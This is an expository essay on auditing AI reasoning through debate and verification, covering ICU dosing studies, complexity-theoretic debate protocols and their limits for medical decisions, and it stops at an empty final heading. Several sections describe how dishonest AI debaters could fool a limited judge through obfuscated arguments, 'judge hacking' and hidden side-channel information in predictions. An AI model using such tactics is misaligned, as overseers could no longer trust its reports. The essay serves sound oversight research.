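# Auditing AI reasoning through adversarial debate and verification, and the limits for high-stakes decisions

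## What it means to audit an AI system's reasoning

Auditing an AI system's reasoning means examining the argument or record behind an answer to find whether and where the reasoning went wrong. This is hardest when the system knows the subject better than the person who must decide whether to accept the answer. Debate is one method proposed for that situation. Two AI systems argue against each other, and a judge who may know less than either decides which is right. Three researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems to be honest. Debate might also support decisions in fields such as medicine and law, where one error can do serious harm, but that depends first on what such a check can establish.

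Drug dosing in intensive care is a useful case. Patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often need intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, and nobody knows the best dose of either for a given patient. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors, one at a time, in a mock ward with a mannequin, a chart, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients. For each patient, the doctor prescribed both drugs, saw an AI tool's recommendation on a screen, and prescribed again. The researchers had invented the tool and written its six recommendations, of which four were reasonable and two were dangerous, with an extreme overdose or underdose.

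The doctors were asked whether they would step in if the recommended dose were about to be given automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would have let through about 13 of the 76 dangerous recommendations, though in some of those cases the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have caught the error.

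### Explanation, record, audit and verification

The screen also gave the doctors reasons for the advice: how much better the tool rated its dose than the alternatives, what change in short-term mortality it predicted, which five patient measurements had counted most, and which three past cases had most influenced it. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half the doctors, showed that they looked at the AI screen more when the advice was dangerous. They did not look more at the explanations or go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong.

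An explanation gives reasons why an answer should be right, but it need not describe how the system reached that answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that a plausible explanation is not necessarily a faithful one. The reasoning a model writes before its answer can omit factors that biased the answer. An explanation can still persuade people, but even that effect may be small. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors reviewed sepsis cases on a computer. AI advice without an explanation moved their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors without advice prescribed, and advice with an explanation moved them by 85 ml an hour. The explanation only listed influential measurements, so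 a richer one might have more effect.

An explanation would be useful to the doctor if it gave her a way to test the dose. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person check the answer. If an AI system reports only that there is a path through a maze, the user must trust it or solve the maze. If it also highlights the path, the user can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. A path that crosses a wall doesn't prove the maze has no solution, since another route may exist. Fok and Weld tabulated 29 experimental results, and the explanation allowed this kind of check in only five. Those five were also the only clear cases in which person and AI together did better than either alone. Fok and Weld classified the results themselves, which weakens the evidence somewhat, but the pattern is hard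 to ignore. A sepsis study resembles the cases that had neither this kind of check nor a clear improvement.

A record, by contrast, documents how the answer was produced, including the patient data the system received, the version of the model and the documents it consulted. It would let the doctor establish that the tool had read yesterday's blood pressure or another patient's. But a recommendation can be bad even when the record of it is perfect.

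An audit is a later or outside examination of such a record. *Audit*, from the European Union Agency for Railways, gives the standard definition, which requires a systematic, independent and documented process carried out by people who are not responsible for what they examine. The prescribing doctor therefore cannot audit her own decision. An audit usually comes after the patient has received the drug, but the hospital can use it to find where the error arose and protect the next patient. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies the word to companies that build the most capable AI systems, whose safety and security practices are examined by outsiders with access to non-public information. A model could still get a patient's dose wrong even if its company had passed such an audit.

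Verification is any procedure that tests whether an output is correct, from a colleague's second opinion to a machine-checked proof. Engineers use the word more strictly. The glossary entry *verification* from NIST, the US standards institute, requires objective evidence that "specified requirements have been fulfilled". A hospital can specify a maximum dose and a limit on how fast the dose may rise, and a doctor can confirm that an AI tool's recommendation meets both. The doctor cannot verify that the tool has found the best dose for a particular patient, because nobody can specify what that dose is.

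Researchers score a judge or a check against ground truth, the known correct answer. Festor and colleagues had none, so they made their unsafe doses extreme enough that most clinicians would reject them, and had independent specialists review the scenarios. Most research on debate avoids this problem by using questions with settled answers. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at Oxford, objects in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that results from such questions may not carry over to questions without clear answers.

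Regulators have to choose among these things too. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers software that the law exempts from medical device rules. The law firm Covington explains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that, to qualify for the exemption, the software should, among other conditions, enable a health professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation. Software can easily display a basis, but the sepsis experiments suggest that doctors may not examine it more closely when the advice is dangerous, and they have little reason to do so if they cannot test it.

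A false acceptance occurs when a check passes a wrong answer. More checking can reduce false acceptances, but Zhang and colleagues show that every further check also gives a correct answer another chance to fail. The doctors' 29% shows that this happens in practice. Their paper also offers a simple way to think about the value of one check. Suppose an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the schedule must meet 20 requirements. If there is a single conflict, an organiser who tests one requirement at random has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it. If somebody who had already found the conflict pointed to it, the organiser would need only one comparison to confirm it.

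### Judging what one cannot solve

Debate is a form of scalable oversight, in which people or weaker models supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the observation that supervision gets harder as tasks do. A person can demonstrate simple tasks, such as labelling a picture. She can also judge some tasks she cannot perform, such as a robot landing a backflip. On harder tasks, the flaws in an answer may be too subtle for her to notice. A second system might point out a flaw, but she then has to decide whether the flaw is real, and that may take a further objection to the first.

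Proponents of debate often compare it to the board game Go. A novice shown one move by a champion program cannot tell whether it is good. But if a second copy of the program replies and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score. The merit of the first move depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, and one game between strong players is evidence about the whole tree. BlueDot Impact's *Can we make AI systems safer by having them debate each other?* compares debate to a jury trial, where jurors who know neither law nor forensics still decide between prosecution and defence. I would put less weight on the jury analogy, because a Go score is exact, whereas courts seldom learn independently whether a verdict was right.

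### The debate game

In a debate, two debaters see a question and each gives an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true thing, and that debater wins. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

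Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali because it is warmer, and the judge starts to favor Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The debaters follow the one line of argument they most dispute instead of listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali, and a debater who abandons its answer loses. If Alice had switched to Hawaii after hearing about Bali, Bob should have won, because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. These constraints keep debates short and, in theory, let a judge who can make only quick checks settle far harder questions than the judge could alone.

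In the debate proposal, both debaters may argue for the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood as one side might in a courtroom. Its designers hope that training will push both towards the truth. They intended debate as a training method rather than an audit, and a trained system can simply state its answer without debating. A hospital that held a debate over one patient's dose would be using the method for a different purpose, and would need evidence that it works for that purpose.

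Debate depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy and training rewards it, but in a subject where it fails, the same training rewards the better liar. The paper treats the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting, and raises the particular concern that people judge arguments by what they already believe. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls a debater's exploitation of such biases "judge hacking."

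### The image experiment

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) tested debate on a toy problem without language. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen lit pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four. In the debate, two players who could see the whole image chose the pixels instead. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time. They could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them. The judge then picked whichever of the two claimed digits better fitted the revealed pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

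The comparison is not quite like for like, because the judge chose among ten digits on its own but between two in the debate. To compensate, the liar was counted as winning an image if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. In another version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong. The honest player's win rate then fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. So roughly half of the gain with six pixels, and more than two-thirds of it with four, came from making the liar commit to a digit in advance.

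The dishonest player found it particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The paper suggests this was probably because players could show only lit pixels, so the honest player could not point to the dark gap where an 8 would have had a stroke. An honest debater needs a way to show the judge the decisive evidence, and in these cases the rules prevented it.

In this experiment, a search program with full access to the judge chose the pixels, as a stand-in for ideal debaters. Because no player was trained, the result could not show whether training leads to honesty. The researchers also built a website where two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each could reveal one pixel. The researchers found lying extremely difficult in informal play and left proper trials for later.

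### Consultancy and the capability gap

To find out whether the opponent adds anything, researchers need a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. Anyone who questions a chatbot about its answer is in something like a consultancy, including the doctor at the AI screen. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, to imitate the worst case of a model that has learned to sound right. In later results based on this setup, debate can look good merely because the consultant was made to argue for wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) drops that requirement for this reason.

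Debate in this sense also differs from the technique in which several copies of a model discuss a question until they agree or take a vote. That technique has no judge to persuade, and copies that share a mistake can agree on it.

The capability gap is the difference in ability between the system under review and the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) expresses it in Elo points, the chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in 11. Most experiments create the gap by withholding information from the judge. In the image game, the players saw the picture and the judge did not. Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a story and showed the judge only the passages they quoted, with software marking each quotation as genuine. Each quotation narrows that kind of gap, but a gap in reasoning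 may persist because the judge can have all the evidence and still fail to follow it. Some of the doctors in the study by Nagendran and colleagues complained that the measurements the AI tool cited made no physiological sense. The tool may have been wrong, or it may have found a pattern that doctors do not use, and the doctors could not have determined which from the screen.

### Low and high stakes

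How much auditing matters depends on how much damage a few errors can do. Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. In his formal version, ρ is the most value that any single decision can destroy, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on what happened. The setting is low-stakes when ρk, the damage possible before a correction takes effect, is small compared with the total value at stake.

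In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) build their argument for debate on a low-stakes setting, where an AI research assistant works in a sealed data centre that its developers regularly reset. They accept that the assistant will sometimes be wrong and argue that this setting can tolerate its errors. By contrast, choosing a vasopressor dose in intensive care is a high-stakes decision, because one or a few errors can cause serious or irreversible harm. Retraining the model does nothing for a patient who has already received a large overdose. Low stakes in Christiano's sense don't guarantee safety either. He warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people don't understand, even if no single step does much damage.

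## How debate reduces a long argument to one checkable step

The mathematical case for debate is that a judge can settle a dispute over a million steps of reasoning by checking one of them. The proofs come from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. They assume that the judge is a fast but limited program and that the debaters are far more powerful and always argue as well as possible. Whether the result applies to a tax return or a diagnosis depends on whether the proofs' assumptions hold there.

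### What a limited judge can decide

Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question, such as its square or cube. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve fast. NP is the class of problems where a computer can quickly confirm a yes answer, given the right evidence. For example, finding the factors of a huge number is hard, but anyone can check two factors by multiplying them. PSPACE includes both classes. It contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. The time can be astronomically long because the computer can reuse its memory. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly.

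Irving and colleagues matched these classes to kinds of supervision. A judge alone can settle questions in P, and a judge who receives evidence from one system can settle questions in NP. With an opponent, the judge can settle whether Alice has a claim that survives every reply Bob could make. Each further turn adds another layer, and if the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle everything in PSPACE. The proof is short because mathematicians already knew how to turn any PSPACE problem into a game that the first player can win exactly when the answer is yes. The judge only applies the rules at the end. The debaters therefore have to play optimally. If the answer is yes, Alice has a winning line of argument, but a weaker Alice might miss it, and the judge would then reach the wrong verdict despite applying the rules correctly.

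Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes, which a small case can illustrate. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must also give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. She claims four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second count, because there are only two primes from 9 to 16. Alice then splits that range, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob disputes 13 to 16. She claims one prime in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16, and Bob disputes 15 and 16. Alice must now say which of those two numbers is prime. If she names 15, the judge only has to check that it is 3 × 5.

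If Alice's total is false, her figure for at least one half must also be false, so splitting the range cannot hide the error. A range of a million numbers takes 20 rounds, and a range covering all numbers up to 100 digits takes about 330. The judge only has to do some addition and test one number. But Alice has to know the true count, and for the 100-digit range the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 10⁵⁰ steps. They call these results "analogies only" and do not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

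### Cross-examination

The halving game needs many turns, but cross-examination needs only one move from each side. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, describe the task as a circuit, which is a computation broken into tiny steps. Each step takes two bits, each a 0 or a 1, and combines them by a fixed rule. One such rule gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. Everyone knows the layout of the circuit, and the judge can look up the starting data. The debate then runs as follows:

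1. Alice writes down the result of every step, ending with her answer.
2. Bob either accepts her work or gives the number of one step whose result, he says, does not follow from its two inputs.
3. The judge looks up what Alice wrote for that step and for its two inputs, and applies the rule. If the result does not match, Bob wins. If it does, Alice wins.

Bob can also win by pointing out that Alice's last line contradicts the answer she is defending.

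If Alice's answer is wrong, her list must contain an earliest wrong result. The inputs to that step are right, so the result cannot follow from them, and Bob can point to the step. If all her steps are right, any step Bob picks will pass. The judge never learns whether the inputs to the disputed step are correct, but doesn't need to, because a single step that doesn't follow from its inputs is enough to show that the list is not a correct computation.

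The judge reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of steps in the computation. The logarithm is the length of Bob's step number in binary, and the other 3 bits are Alice's result for that step and its two inputs. A computation of 1,024 (2¹⁰) steps needs a 10-bit step number, so the judge reads 13 bits. For a computation about a thousand times as long, with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps, the judge reads 23 bits.

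Those 23 bits don't include most of the work. Alice writes down more than a million results, Bob has to check them, and the judge has to know how the circuit fits together. A step in a written argument is also much larger than a bit and might take a person an hour to assess, so the judge may need a lot of time even though the bound limits how many places she has to look.

### How little the judge has to read

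Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict when one debater is honest and plays perfectly. The length of the debate does not count. Their main theorem is that the problems debate can efficiently decide are exactly those for which this number grows no faster than a multiple of log n, where n is the length of the question in bits. "Efficiently" means with a debate of moderate length and a fast judge. (Strictly, the class is slightly larger than PSPACE, because the judge may also use a crib sheet that depends only on the length of the question.)

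The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. After an ordinary debate of thousands of lines between Alice and Bob, the judge would have to read all of it and follow a long procedure to reach a verdict. Because the judge is fast, this procedure has no more steps than some fixed power of n. Alice writes out the whole procedure, ending with the verdict, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. The number of bits Bob needs to identify it grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, which is at most a multiple of log n, and this gives the bound. The theorem also needs the converse, that a judge who reads so little can decide nothing outside the class. Such a judge can only ever reach a moderate number of places in the transcript, so the debaters can drop the rest, and a table of moderate size can list everything the judge might do.

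If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, because ten yes-or-no readings, for example, can lead to only about a thousand different places in the question. For a million-bit question of this kind, the minimum is about 20 readings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 are enough however hard the problem is, but their theorem shows only that some multiple of that number is enough. If the judge's procedure took n³ steps, their formula would give about 63 readings.

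Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) had earlier proved, in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, that a judge who chooses where to look partly at random can decide any PSPACE problem after reading a fixed number of bits of the debate. That number excludes what the judge reads of the question itself, and a judge who relies on chance accepts some risk of a wrong verdict.

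The 2026 theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so little reading is enough when the debaters' computing power is limited too, and whether debates between real language models follow the pattern.

### Doubly-efficient debate and human judgment

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, it doesn't matter how much work the honest one must do. Real systems have limits, so a liar could produce in a minute an argument that an honest opponent would need a century to refute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, ruled this out for one class of tasks. If a task takes T steps, their honest debater can win with work proportional to T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. For a task of a million steps, that is roughly 20 times the work of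 doing the task, up to a constant factor. They call the debate doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount to do. This result is the closest the early theory came to proving that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The proof applies only where the debaters can write out their reasoning in full and careful people could, with enough time, check all of it.

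The 2023 paper also covers tasks that depend on human judgment, such as deciding whether a contract clause means what the client intended, which no program can calculate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model the people who make such judgments as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they learned in training. The judge consults actual people, and only those queries count towards the human effort required. In the simplest version, where people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of queries stays fixed however long the task is. A developer could then train a model to draft long contracts while lawyers examined only a few sentences of each.

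Human judgment is also the reason the theory needs two debaters. A 1992 theorem shows that a single untrusted system can convince a limited judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem without an opponent. But the method turns the problem into algebra, and nobody can do that to a person's judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that without an opponent, if the answer depends on every judgment in a long list of human judgments, the judge has to check them all. If an opponent can point to the bad one, the judge doesn't have to check the rest.

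People also disagree with each other, so in the main protocol Alice predicts how often they will answer yes to a question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in that study. If Bob disputes the prediction, the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise Bob wins.

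The number of human ratings grows with K², where K measures how far the final answer can move when human judgments shift slightly. It doesn't depend on the length of the task, but with K = 1 the formula in the published protocol still gives about 20 million ratings of the one disputed step. The proof only required that the number not grow with task length, and better constants could presumably reduce it a lot.

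The judge also has to allow for small errors in Alice's predictions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that Alice can use this allowance to shift her predictions slightly up or down, giving the judge information unrelated to the question, and still win. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. So even a debate that ends in the right verdict may have influenced the judge in other ways.

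These human ratings are used only in training. Once the models are in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still run the debate, but without human judgment. The user would trust Alice's answer unless Bob objected, so a doctor using such a system would in effect rely on Bob to catch Alice's errors.

### Programs, tax returns and diagnoses

Applied to an argument outside mathematics, the proofs need three things to be true:

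- The judge can check each step on its own, without following the rest of the argument.
- Whenever the answer is wrong, the opponent can find a faulty step and will point to it.
- The judge is right about the step she sees.

A dispute over a computer program can meet all three. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) built a system that lets customers check whether the outside firms they pay to train or run AI models did the work properly. The customer gives the same job to two firms. If their results differ, a referee compares digital fingerprints of their saved work to find the first training step where they differ, then the first operation within that step where they differ. The referee recomputes only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The customer gets the right result if at least one firm is honest, but the referee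 can accept a wrong one if both cheat.

Even here, making the steps checkable took extra work, because computers round off decimals. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, so two honest firms with different chips could disagree. Arun and colleagues wrote software that keeps the order the same, which adds about 60% overhead on a small language model. That is far less than the overhead of a cryptographic proof that a firm ran the program correctly, which takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running it. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that a related protocol, in which competing parties check each other's computations, is already in commercial use.

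Debate works almost as well on the arithmetic in a tax calculation. For example, a return shows an income of 60,000, subtracts an allowance of 12,000 and applies a 20% rate to the rest. Alice writes 8,600 as the tax due. Bob recomputes the return and points to that line. To check it, the judge needs to know only the published rate and multiplies 48,000 by 0.2 to get 9,600.

Other parts of the return are harder to check. Whether a spare room counts as an office is a matter of judgment, and a judge who is not a tax lawyer may get it wrong. Income the taxpayer left out does not appear on any line, so the total can be false even when every step follows correctly. Cross-examination assumes that the judge can look up the true starting data, which for a tax return means bank records and receipts.

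A diagnosis can fail all three conditions. Suppose Alice argues that a confused patient with low blood pressure has sepsis, and one step in her argument is that high blood lactate points to infection. Lactate also rises after a seizure or in liver failure, so the judge cannot assess that step without the rest of the patient's history. Medicine has no equivalent of a circuit's layout to determine in advance which findings bear on which conclusion.

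Bob may also suspect that the diagnosis is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that his chance of finding it then depends heavily on how the argument is structured. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support some statement, and lists 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the statement, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding one of these by picking at random. If she lists only 50 papers, a single wrong one is enough to overturn the majority, and his chance may be as low as 1 in 50. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win outright if he can show that Alice's argument is too fragile.

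That rule would be awkward in medicine, where doctors sometimes diagnose a disease by ruling out, say, 20 others, and a mistake about any of them would overturn the diagnosis. Sturdier arguments also take many debates to check if they have many layers. With a 1 in 4 chance at each of five levels, Bob would reach a false claim at the bottom in only about 1 debate in 1,000. Li and colleagues prove that for arguments of that shape, no protocol can do fundamentally better as long as it treats human judgment as a black box. In the worst case, an obfuscated argument, neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate the error.

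Debate needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, and Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on either condition. They propose dropping the opponent and having the judge spot-check a single system's work. This is sound if the conclusion would still hold with a small share of the judgments wrong. A diagnosis that depends on ruling out 20 diseases doesn't meet that condition, because a single wrong judgment would invalidate it.

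The judge's own errors play almost no part in the theory, because the oracle's answer is correct by definition. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, give an example in which the oracle is a physician. An employer needs to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, and the physician answers questions about the employee's confidential medical records. The researchers suggest that the physician digitally sign each answer so that anyone can later confirm she gave it. They prove that with signed answers the check no longer needs an honest opponent, though the physician could still be wrong.

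A judge can check some steps in a diagnosis just as they can check the tax arithmetic, such as whether a potassium reading matches the laboratory report or whether a nurse multiplied a dose by the patient's actual weight. But many serious errors are omissions. Bob can object that Alice never considered a particular disease, but if nobody has ordered the test for it, neither debater can show the judge whether the patient has it.

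## When the error cannot be found or the judge is wrong

In the prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half of the range contained Alice's false count. People who argue about harder questions often lack that knowledge. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports this problem in debates between people on physics problems. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but were weak at physics. Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop most of them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it meant, so the researchers let the opponent question a teammate of the debater who had seen the debate only up to that statement. They found no rule that stopped the obfuscated argument.

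### An error nobody can locate

Suppose a confused patient has liver disease and no infection, but Alice claims that she has sepsis. The patient's blood lactate is high, and she had a seizure before anyone measured it. Alice makes two claims:

1. The lactate was already high before the seizure.
2. If it was already high before the seizure, the patient has sepsis.

Together, these claims imply sepsis. Bob has seen many similar patients and is confident that this one doesn't have sepsis, so one of the claims must be false. If the lactate was high before the seizure, the liver disease had raised it and claim 2 is false. If it was normal, claim 1 is false. Nobody took blood before the seizure, so neither debater can tell which claim is false.

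Alice can then support each claim with two more of the same kind. Barnes and Christiano show in formal logic that if each split depends on a fact equally likely to be true or false, exactly one of the four resulting claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds of splitting, 1,023 of the 1,024 claims would be true. Bob could say only that each has about a 0.1% chance of being false, and a judge who examined one at random would almost certainly find nothing wrong with it.

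The obstacle can also be computation rather than missing evidence. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, although a quick test proves that it is not prime. If Alice claims that it is prime, she can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range is empty. Bob knows that this is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which range contains a factor. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard and discount Bob's failure to find a factor. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they were studying and saw no easy way to find the error without examining every step. They did not test systematically whether other experts could find the errors.

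A rule against long or delicate arguments would also exclude honest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two honest physics arguments, and each had reached about 30 claims when it was less than half complete. Bob says that Alice's argument contains an error somewhere but he can't tell where, and a dishonest critic can say the same of an honest argument. Bob may have better grounds, but if they come from long experience of similar cases, as much expert knowledge in medicine does, he may be unable to convey them to the judge.

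Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checks would expose it when it was wrong, either because it is still short enough for them to catch a single error or because many steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to be wrong. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the version people can judge may be far too long to write out, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to split the argument and explore only part of it, which gives Alice a chance to hide an error.

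### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, dropped the requirement that Bob find the error. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that Bob's figure agrees with her answer.
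2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few parts that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on each other.
4. Bob's new figures imply a probability for the claim that Alice split. If it differs from his earlier figure in the direction she predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference and Bob loses the same amount. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
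5. Alice chooses one part to pursue, and the debate returns to step 2 with that part as the claim.
6. In the last round, the judge answers the remaining question directly. Alice's reward then depends on how far Bob's figure was from the judge's answer, and again on whether she predicted the direction.

In the sepsis example, Bob first puts the probability of sepsis near zero. He then gives each of Alice's two claims a 50% chance of being true and adds that exactly one of them is true. Those figures still imply that the patient doesn't have sepsis, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. If she pursues the claim about the earlier lactate, she has to say whether 50% is too high or too low. She doesn't know either, so on average she earns nothing.

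The same rules protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. If she makes a true claim and Bob gives it only a 10% chance, she says his figure is too low and splits the claim into parts. Bob can either give the parts their proper probabilities, which contradicts his 10%, or underrate at least one of them. Alice pursues the part he underrated most, and if he never corrects himself, the judge eventually rules on that part. The rewards grow by a fixed factor each round, so what she gains when Bob is caught outweighs anything she lost earlier.

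### What the guarantee requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice can answer every part correctly and her argument is stable, her average score is at least a certain minimum, however powerful Bob is. They also prove that whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with not much more computing power can limit her average score to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she gets right, so she does best by answering correctly.

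An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. That is, if each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number. In the example of the 99 papers, ρ is about 4 if Alice lists 66 of them and 50 if she lists only 50. If a conclusion needs every step, ρ equals the number of steps, so a 1% doubt about each of 20 steps can become a 20% doubt about the conclusion.

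Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small in empirical science and legal argument, where people combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. This is plausible when several witnesses independently place a suspect at the scene, but less so when ownership of a piece of land depends on an unbroken chain of 30 past sales. Mathematical proofs are the extreme case, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving any proofs in an argument to a proof checker.

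Alice loses when her argument is unstable, even if she is right, because the protocol cannot distinguish a correct unstable argument from an obfuscated one. This rule prevents false acceptances, but rejecting a correct diagnosis can also harm a patient. Alice can still win if she finds one stable argument for the same conclusion.

The guarantee has other limits that matter for high-stakes use:

- It applies to the average over many questions and allows errors on individual ones. Suppose ρ is 4 and the debate has five levels. To guarantee that Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly, the theorem requires that her argument be unstable on no more than about 1 question in 400,000, and that she be unable to answer the parts equally rarely.
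- Bob's work can grow steeply with the number of parts. Each extra part in a split multiplies the bound on his work by eight, so ten parts multiply it by about a billion. Alice can therefore split a claim into only a few parts at a time.
- The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to train one. The procedure that constructs him needs the true answers at every step, and if developers had those they would not need a debate.

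The paper's main theorem was originally wrong because the definition of stability was faulty. Three researchers, who are now among the paper's authors, found the error and corrected it.

### Random checks

Li and colleagues replaced Bob's probabilities with random checks. In their protocol, Alice splits her claim into parts and says whether each is true. Bob wins outright if the argument is too fragile, meaning that ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a part at random, with higher odds for the parts that matter most, and Alice must split and defend it in the same way. At the lowest level, the judge rules on a single part, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

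This guarantee holds for each question separately. An honest Alice with a sturdy argument always wins, and Bob doesn't need to know which parts are false or how Alice plans to cheat. But a single debate exposes a wrong answer only occasionally, so the judge has to run many. With a limit of 4 at each of five levels, about 3,000 debates give a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer, and each can end in a human judgment. That is far less work than checking the whole argument, which has about 9.5 billion parts at the lowest level if Alice splits every claim into 99 parts. Still, making up to 3,000 human judgments is more realistic for training a model than for deciding one patient's treatment.

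Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because no other protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can use far fewer judgments for the same argument. In the example, any such protocol needs at least about 900 judgments to be right 95% of the time. A protocol that needed fewer would have to exploit how people reach their judgments. The guarantee also assumes that everyone agrees beforehand on how the parts of the argument combine into a conclusion. Like the rest of the theory, it assumes that the judge's final answer is correct.

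### A test with small models

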